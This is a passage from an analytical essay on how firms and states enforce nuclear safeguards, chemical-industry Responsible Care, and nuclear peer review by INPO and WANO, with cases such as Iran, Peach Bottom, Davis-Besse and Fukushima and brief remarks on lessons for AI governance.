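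In September 2011 the main reactor exporters, including Westinghouse, Areva, Toshiba and GE Hitachi, adopted *Principles of Conduct*, which they had negotiated over three years in meetings organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The principles cover safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and business ethics. The companies undertook, for example, to look at a customer country's safeguards before selling it a reactor. The principles are voluntary, and no outside body inspects the signatories or can fine them.

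The *Principles of Conduct* were aimed at the wrong firms as a response to Khan. A reactor costs billions, takes years to sell and already needs government approval, so a secret weapons programme is unlikely to order one from Westinghouse. It is more likely to order pumps from a small company that has never heard of the principles. The principles may still help with safety and accident liability, where export law requires less of vendors.

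Suppliers can help more directly by reporting strange orders. The sales staff at a pump maker know what a normal customer asks for, and they see an enquiry months before an export officer does. If the buyer gives up, the officer never sees it. The German vacuum company Leybold, whose equipment had turned up in secret programmes, adopted a policy in the early 1990s of refusing suspicious sales even where the law allowed them. The IAEA later set up a small unit to study procurement and asked firms to pass on suspicious enquiries voluntarily. But a firm that turns down an order loses the sale, perhaps to a less careful competitor, and only a licensing law applies to both firms.

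### North Korea said no

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon site indicated that it had done so several times over a number of years. American satellite images also suggested that the site had two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

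The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance that April and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the council only asked North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the reactor from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The council imposed nuclear sanctions only after that test, more than 13 years after the first finding. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

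### Iran, from the first referral to late 2026

An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The agency then found particles of highly enriched uranium in its samples, which Iran said had arrived on imported second-hand parts. Much of the evidence later supported this explanation, since the parts had come from Pakistan through Khan's network.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions over the next four years, but Iran kept adding centrifuges. In 2015 it accepted tight limits on enrichment and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

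On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States soon joined. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to UN News (2025). In September, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, signed an agreement in Cairo to bring inspectors back. Iran soon declared the agreement void and by November had done nothing to carry it out, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts.

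A finding of non-compliance carries no automatic penalty. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall report" it to the Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, counts three times that the board put off reporting Iran. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, said the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

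The board finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" (*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The veto did not lift the sanctions, which Britain, France and Germany had brought back in 2025 through a procedure in the old nuclear deal. But Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions expired in October 2025. They had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, The National reported, and the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work.

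In a General Assembly debate on the veto, China's delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The second round began on 28 February 2026 and also hit nuclear sites.

The most urgent problem is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The IAEA estimated it at 440.9 kg just before the 2025 attacks, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. It would then need only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency believes that over 200 kg is still at one site but cannot check.

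Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed plants, but that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). In a confidential report on 13 November, the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

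Grossi told the board at its November meeting that the only inspections in the previous three months had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The four Western governments told the same meeting that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the other sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador had argued in September that the strikes made safe access "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added a political condition, saying the agency could not demand inspections of the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

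### Means, authority or will?

Limits in detection technology were seldom the main obstacle. Samples from Yongbyon showed within months that North Korea's declaration was false. Centrifuge plants are the exception, because one big enough to supply a bomb can fit in an ordinary industrial building, uses little power and releases almost nothing a distant sensor could detect. An exile group revealed the centrifuge plant at Natanz. Even with the Additional Protocol in force, inspectors usually need a tip about where to sample.

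Gaps in legal authority explain more of what safeguards missed in Iraq and in the Khan network. Inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine right to enter the next building, and the Dutch government had no clear power to stop the export of the steel tubes. Embarrassed by each scandal, governments closed many of these gaps within a few years. But they had chosen not to look hard before then, so even these cases were partly failures of will.

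In North Korea and Iran the agency had the legal right to inspect, and it accurately reported that it could not. The Security Council then failed to agree on what to do. Russia and China helped to sanction Iran after the 2006 referral but opposed the 2026 referral, although the statute and voting rules were the same. The United States had also made compliance less attractive by abandoning a deal that Iran was keeping, and the bombing caused inspectors to lose track of uranium they had been measuring until that week.

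Private plant operators had little to do with the secret programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Governments ran them, so more honest bookkeeping by companies would not have exposed them. Companies mattered as suppliers, but states had a poor record of controlling those too, since many of the firms that sold to Pakistan in the 1970s broke no law.

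## Two industry-run safety programmes with different results

Private operators could do little about secret weapons programmes, but they have strong reasons to prevent accidents in their own plants. The chemical and nuclear industries each set up a programme to police themselves after a disaster. Chemical companies created Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO has by far the better reputation, but its effect is much harder to test.

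### What chemical firms promised after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. The gas that escaped killed thousands of people. The equipment for cooling the tank and burning off leaks was out of service. In August 1985, a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard for American manufacturers to dismiss Bhopal as irrelevant to them.

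Canadian chemical producers launched the Responsible Care safety programme in 1985. The CMA, the American trade association that helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted its own version a few years later. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

American chemical firms shared a reputation problem. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful firm therefore got little credit for its care and suffered when a careless one had an accident.

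Every CMA member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the handling of products after sale. They specified activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

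Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The CMA could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA held back partly out of timidity and partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

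In 1996 the CMA added an optional peer review. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for breaches of the law (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

### Did the members pollute less?

Researchers could test Responsible Care because federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Congress passed the law in 1986 in response to Bhopal, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

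King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the CMA, and they owned about a third of the plants. The study compared them with the rest of the chemical industry.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They took the weights from the rules on accidental spills, which require a firm to report a spill of the most toxic chemicals at one pound and of the mildest at 5,000 pounds. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

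Large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990, when Responsible Care was in force, non-members improved faster than before while members kept to about the same pace.

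King and Lenox suggest that some firms used membership as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, a dirty firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing very little.

The study's main weakness is that firms chose whether to join. Members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, such as older plants or products that are harder to make cleanly. King and Lenox tried to address this by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The harmful effect was then no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. But few firms changed status during those years, so this comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox reasonably concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit and only uncertain evidence of harm.

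Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, had more data and dealt better with self-selection. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their method relies on companies joining with all their plants or none. Suppose regulators in New Jersey are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Researchers can focus on memberships that arise this way and compare the Louisiana plant with a similar one whose owner stayed out.

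They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of average reductions.

This method fails if companies apply lessons from one plant at another. If Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey affects both places directly. The researchers also had no output figures for each plant, so they used its number of employees as a rough substitute. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered fewer plants, found no difference on average in most versions of the test and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. That is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 15.9 percent. But neither pair of researchers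 found that members had cut pollution faster than comparable firms, which was the purpose of the pollution code.

### Fewer accidents, and no visible gain from certification

The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied similar methods to 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

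The larger estimate also depends on the assumption that pollution regulators can push a firm into Responsible Care without making its plants safer in other ways. That may not hold, because an inspector who makes a plant replace leaking pipes probably also reduces the risk of fire.

Both findings can be right. An explosion harms the firm itself, while lawful emissions mostly harm its neighbours and cost the firm money to cut. A programme that offers advice but no penalties should therefore do more to prevent explosions than to reduce emissions, which is roughly what these studies found.

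The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme in 2002. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the council, responded to criticism of the programme's pollution record by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. The research may have contributed to the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal government report attributed a direct role in the reform to his study with Lenox. Another reason was that government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so a firm that only followed the codes was doing little beyond its legal duty.

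From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm to inspect its headquarters and a selection of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass the first audit and must renew their certificate every three years.

Critics had asked for this outside check, but two studies found that it made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often they happened or how bad they were.

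Certification may have had a small benefit even though the result was not statistically significant. And if members had already prevented most of the easily avoidable accidents in the 1990s, certification had less left to achieve. But the design of the audit is a simpler explanation, because auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and working towards them. A company with a well-organised system can pass even if its goals are unambitious.

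### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but nobody had made sure that the Three Mile Island crew knew about it.

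President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and its work helped to persuade the industry to set up INPO that year. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mainly from members' dues. Roughly a third of the technical staff were on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. All board members were senior executives of member companies.

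INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation, which each plant undergoes about every two years. Before the visit, a team of 15 to 20 people studies the plant's performance data. The team includes INPO staff, experienced reactor operators and other specialists from rival companies, and some people from the host company. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

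At the plant, the team watches people work. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a trade union branch at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, told its members that 20 INPO evaluators had spent two weeks there in 2021 observing jobs around the site. Evaluators also watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies and, where possible, see the plant refuel or restart. They compare their observations with a long list of performance objectives that INPO and the industry wrote together. These objectives often go beyond federal regulations, which set a minimum, because INPO asks for excellence.

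At the end of the visit, the team meets the company's chief executive and lists strengths and areas for improvement. It may also share hunches that it leaves out of the written report, such as a feeling that a plant is becoming complacent. The company replies in writing with the corrective steps it will take, and the next visiting team checks whether it took them.

The chief executive also receives a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). As of 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than ten years. In 2021 the union branch at Nine Mile Point described a scale of 1 to 4 and said its plant had a 2.

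INPO keeps these ratings from the public. It encourages plants to let the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, read their reports on site, but members may not share them outside the company. Chief executives, however, saw every company's rating by name at an annual meeting, which Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO's first decade, describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The top-rated executives received applause, while those with the lowest ratings had to sit among the people whose opinion probably mattered most to them.

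Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. Because the operators own it, they share one another's losses. INPO members that belong to NEIL have authorised INPO to show it their evaluation reports, and NEIL looks for anything that affects whether it can insure those members. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter from the chief executive to the company's board and finally suspend its membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member.

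### Hostages of each other

Rees argues that competing companies accept this because an accident at one plant harms them all. Most of the public cannot judge whether one reactor is safer than another, so a meltdown anywhere turns people against all of them. It also leads the regulator to impose new rules on every plant, as happened after Three Mile Island. A company with billions of dollars in a reactor cannot escape the damage by moving into another business. It therefore has a direct interest in how well the least competent company trains its operators, and will accept inspectors in its own control room if they also inspect the others'.

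At that time companies lost little business through the bargain, because most had regional monopolies. A company in Illinois could explain a maintenance trick to one in Georgia without losing customers.

David Victor, a policy scholar at the University of California, San Diego, wants AI companies to build something similar. He used Rees's phrase in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* and said the operators had realised that the industry was only as viable as its worst performer. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, as he disclosed in the Los Angeles Times, so he is not a neutral witness to its success.

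But chemical companies were hostages of each other too. The polls that worried the CMA in the 1980s showed this, and the CMA responded with Responsible Care. The argument explains well why firms start a programme together, but it explains less well what happens when a member refuses to improve.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which operated two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was such a member. According to Rees, INPO had complained to the company about the plant for years, and its managers had made promises they did not keep. They already faced every available form of peer pressure, including the annual meeting.

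In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. It investigated, and on 31 March it ordered the company to shut both reactors.

In its first recovery plan, the company put most of the blame on the operators. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that the problem was senior management and that the plan would not fix it. The company's chairman and its president both left within a few months. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989, two years after the order.

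INPO understood the problem at Peach Bottom better than the NRC did, and much earlier. But its advice changed nothing until a shutdown was costing the company money every day. The confidentiality that makes managers frank with INPO also meant that people living near the plant knew nothing of the complaints. King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one ended in a shutdown order. INPO rarely does this because a company that expects to be reported has less reason to be open with the evaluators.

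### Davis-Besse

Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the corrosion at Davis-Besse until it had nearly breached the reactor vessel. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. It leaked through a crack in the vessel's lid and ate into the steel for several years. The leak left signs, including rust that clogged the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that staff had to replace the filters every few days. In March 2002 workers found a hole in the lid more than six inches deep. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water.

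INPO's teams had evaluated the plant repeatedly while the hole was growing, and the NRC had inspectors based at the site. In 2001 the NRC told operators of similar reactors to check their lids for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency accepted an inspection in mid-February 2002 instead. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the company had influenced the decision.

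INPO's evaluators came from companies with the same kind of reactor and the same commercial pressures, and they may have shared FirstEnergy's assumption that boric acid on a hot lid would dry out harmlessly. That would be a general weakness of peer review, because experts from one industry can share a mistake. The NRC, by contrast, suspected that something was wrong and had the power to act, but it let the plant keep running.

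INPO treated the incident as a failure of safety culture at the plant, meaning that managers and staff had put other things ahead of safety. It circulated a report in 2002, and by 2007 every US plant had carried out the report's recommendations. In 2003 it began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type. It published eight principles of safety culture in 2004 and added them to its evaluation standards the next year. The industry had failed to respond this quickly and thoroughly after the stuck valve in 1977.

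### Better numbers with several causes

American nuclear plants have improved substantially since Three Mile Island. INPO reported in 2007 that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output, and that the median had since risen above 91 percent. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about six per plant each year to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. The fleet has continued to perform well since then, at least by the government's measures. For 2025, the NRC put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which means extra inspections (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors*).

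INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. All the operators joined at once, so no American plants were left outside INPO to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem as a reason for studying chemical firms instead.

Much else changed in the same years. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979 and put more inspectors at the plants. Owners closed some of the worst reactors, which raised average performance. Operators also replaced troublesome equipment such as steam generators. From the late 1990s many states let power companies compete, so an idle reactor cost its owner more, and large companies with several plants bought reactors from smaller companies that had struggled to run them. High output and few emergency shutdowns suggest good maintenance, but they are only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown. Davis-Besse, for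 example, was producing plenty of electricity while acid was corroding its reactor's lid.

INPO's own ratings do not help either. The number of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed about the same over the years because INPO keeps raising its standards.

If researchers had judged Responsible Care in the same way, it would have looked very successful, because the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in the programme's early years. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably not caused the fall. A similar comparison might weaken or strengthen the case for INPO.

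### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 made nuclear operators in other countries dependent on each other's safety as well. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises peer reviews across borders. Nearly every operator of a nuclear power station belongs to it. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in the United States. As of 2007, a WANO review replaced an INPO evaluation at each American plant about once every six years.

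WANO copied the inspections that INPO ran in the United States, but unlike INPO, it had no link to a common insurer and no regulator that could close a plant on its behalf. It kept its reports confidential, and its reviewers focused on how staff ran a plant rather than on whether the design could survive a flood.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of WANO. In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, but WANO did not expel it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant was prepared for about 6 metres. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall, and the company gave the new figure to the Japanese regulator only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly the calculated height flooded the backup generators, and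 three reactors melted down.

A WANO team might have warned of the danger if members had asked it to review flood defences, but it could not have made TEPCO build anything. The Japanese regulator could have forced TEPCO to act but did not. It was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that this was regulatory capture.

Later in 2011 WANO's members agreed to be reviewed every four years and widened the reviews to cover emergency preparation, severe accidents and some aspects of design. The following year Japan's operators set up a national body modelled partly on INPO, and the government created a more independent regulator, which has since refused to let some reactors restart. WANO's reforms made its reviews more useful, but it still depends on national authorities when a member will not follow its advice.

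### Why did the results differ?

| Programme | Who checked | What a member risked by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The firm itself | Embarrassment, and expulsion in theory |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Paid outside auditors | Loss of its certificate |
| INPO | Peers from other operators | Low standing among peers, trouble with insurance, and closer attention from a regulator able to close the plant |
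| WANO before 2011 | Peers from other countries | Embarrassment |

**Number and similarity of firms.** INPO's 27 members all did much the same thing with similar machines, so a visiting operator could see at once that a crew was cutting corners. This helps to explain why INPO's inspections are informative. The CMA's members made everything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres, and an engineer from one plant might learn little from two weeks at another. Shame also works better in a small group, because every chief executive knows the others. But Philadelphia Electric belonged to this small group and still ignored INPO for years.

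**Shared losses.** Companies in each industry share a reputation, but a trade association can protect a reputation with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. King and Lenox see this as a basic weakness of Responsible Care. Nuclear operators also share financial losses, which advertising does not reduce. They jointly own the insurer NEIL, and the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage to the public than that plant's liability insurance covers.

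The best evidence on outside checks comes from Responsible Care's certified years, because the association added auditors while much else stayed the same. The change had no visible effect, which suggests that independent auditors are of little use if they look only at management systems. INPO's evaluators are less independent but look at the actual work. King and Lenox argue that effective self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can also punish. INPO's evaluators are informed, and the NRC is an outsider that can punish.

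**Insurance.** An insurer has its own money at stake and can set conditions that a trade association cannot. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers are most likely to make firms safer where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people other than the firm's customers, because ordinary market pressure is weak in those cases. A reactor fits that description well. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He accepts that insurance can also make firms careless by paying for their mistakes. NEIL's access to INPO's reports must give the findings more weight with finance directors, but it did not make Philadelphia Electric comply before the NRC acted, and nobody has measured its separate effect.

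**A regulator able to close plants** is the explanation with the strongest support from the cases. Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and it also failed at TEPCO in Japan, where the regulator was weak. Rees himself called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Chemical firms also had regulators, including the EPA, but those agencies enforced the law, not the Responsible Care codes, so a firm could ignore the codes without any official response.

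Davis-Besse is the most important exception, because the regulator had all the powers it needed but hesitated to use them. One risk is that officials come to rely on the peer reviewers. Around 1991 a member of Congress was worried about this and asked the GAO, Congress's audit office, whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The NRC and INPO have a formal agreement on how to coordinate their work, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the United States published in May 2026. Sharing information avoids duplicate inspections. But if the NRC relied on INPO to find problems while INPO relied on the NRC to enforce solutions, a fault that INPO's evaluators missed could go unnoticed.

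## Do firms improve the rules or weaken their enforcement?

INPO's evaluators recognised the trouble at Peach Bottom years before the regulator did, but only the regulator could shut the plant. Similarly, in other chemical and nuclear cases, firms often knew best how to examine a plant but seldom punished one another for the problems they found. Governments often failed to punish violations too, so firms are not solely to blame for weak enforcement.

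*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares treaties of this kind by purpose, powers, governance and record of non-compliance. Dividing the cases by task makes the firms' role easier to see.

| Regime | Who wrote the rules | Who measured | Who checked | Who could punish | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States, with proposals from industry | Firms | National authorities and the OPCW | National courts (firms); OPCW members and the Security Council (states) | Syria hid weapons; no state has requested a challenge inspection |
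| Nuclear safeguards | States, with some company staff in the talks | Plant operators | National authorities and the IAEA | The Security Council, after a report from the IAEA's board | Iraq hid a programme; North Korea and Iran shut inspectors out |
| Nuclear export controls | Supplier governments | Exporting firms | National licensing offices | National courts | Khan's network bought goods the lists did not cover |
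| Responsible Care | Trade associations | Firms | The firms themselves; in the US, also paid auditors from 2005 | Trade associations | American members cut pollution no faster than other firms |
| INPO | Operators and INPO staff | Operators | Peers from other operators | INPO and the insurer; separately, the NRC | Peach Bottom ignored advice; evaluators missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse |
| WANO | Operators | Operators | Peers from other countries | WANO, by expulsion only | TEPCO falsified records and stayed a member |

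Firms did the measuring in every case, so that column can't explain why some regimes worked better than others.

### Did firms make the rules technically better?

A rule is technically better if plants can follow it without needless trouble, if it produces more accurate data, or if its mistakes are corrected sooner. Firms did best at making rules workable, most clearly in the facility agreements at chemical plants and the strategic points at nuclear ones. Trial inspections also gave negotiators some evidence that visits to working plants were practical.

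Firms' record on accuracy is mixed. The ICCA suggested that suppliers flag any product on the treaty's schedules, to give laboratories' purchasing managers some warning. This would cost little, and diplomats might not have thought of it. But the CMA also wanted firms to report production in broad ranges, which would have made the data less precise. At the plutonium plant in Tokai, the operator cleaned out its glove boxes and produced a more accurate figure only after the IAEA pressed it to do so.

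Industry bodies can correct mistakes quickly. INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion the year after workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. Governments took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol, and the chemical treaty's members did not change its schedules until 2019. The comparison favors INPO, because a few dozen American companies can agree on something faster than the world's governments can. The OPCW does hold yearly meetings where national authorities and chemical firms discuss how to make plant inspections more efficient and consistent, but governments had trouble finding two suitable representatives who were free on the dates, according to an OPCW note (2019).

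None of this proves that governments needed the firms' help. They could have hired retired plant engineers or run trials in state-owned factories, and to some extent they did. Britain tested inspection procedures at its own military sites. The Karlsruhe engineers who helped develop the idea of strategic points worked at a publicly funded research centre. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, credits civil society with providing technical expertise on the chemical treaty as well as political support.

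Governments could have found most of the chemistry and statistics elsewhere, but they would have found it harder to hire someone who knew a particular plant. A government could order the owner to hand over drawings and production records, though it would largely have to take the owner's word for what a competitor could learn from them. So the firms' distinctive technical contribution was probably narrower than their supporters suggest. They knew which details needed protection, and their consent made intrusive inspections politically easier.

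### Four kinds of weak enforcement

Enforcement can be weak because the rules are lenient, because inspectors make too few checks, because the results stay secret, or because nobody punishes a violation. Firms and governments have each caused all four problems.

Responsible Care's pollution code is the clearest example of a lenient rule that firms wrote for themselves. Governments were more to blame for the weak rules on chemical plants that make unlisted chemicals. The industry had asked for inspections of every capable plant, but a late draft from the Conference on Disarmament still listed monitoring these plants as an issue on which states could not agree. Governments and firms share responsibility for limiting nuclear inspectors to strategic points, since West Germany and Japan negotiated with their own industries in mind.

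It is harder to tell whether firms were responsible for the American exemptions from the chemical treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* described them as an attempt by Congress to give US facilities "a break" from strict monitoring, which would make firms at least the intended beneficiaries. But industry is not known to have requested either the president's right to refuse an inspection or the ban on exporting samples.

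Governments caused most of the shortage of checks under the treaties. They set the OPCW's budget and agreed to the cap on inspections in each country, and only they can request a challenge inspection. Firms share the blame for the slow start to chemical sampling, because the ICCA was in no hurry to solve the practical problems that governments were citing. Before 2005 the American Responsible Care programme required no outside checks, which was entirely the industry's choice.

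INPO and WANO chose to keep their reports from the public. Under the chemical treaty, firms asked for confidentiality and governments granted it. Secrecy is the hardest of the four weaknesses to judge, because it also makes managers more candid. But it prevents neighbours, journalists and investors from pressing the company to act, so someone else must be able to press it.

States can punish firms severely. The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* provides for civil and criminal penalties and the loss of export privileges. Governments that break a treaty face much less certain consequences. Syria kept its vote at the OPCW for years after its first documented attacks as a member, and divisions in the Security Council protected North Korea and later Iran. Other governments were responsible for those failures, while the CMA and WANO were responsible for keeping members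 who ignored their rules.

Firms caused most of the failures in their own programmes, and states caused most of the failures in the treaties. This is partly because of how the regimes are designed, since chemical companies have no vote in the Security Council. Cases where firms and a state could both have acted are more informative. The NRC stepped in at Peach Bottom but hesitated at Davis-Besse, and the Japanese regulator did not act before the Fukushima disaster. The regulators at Davis-Besse and Fukushima already had the power to act, and the firms weakened enforcement by persuading them to hold off or by not bringing the problem to them.

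### What capture theory explains

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A firm that wants help from the state does better to ask for rules that keep competitors out than for a subsidy, which new competitors would soon arrive to share. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

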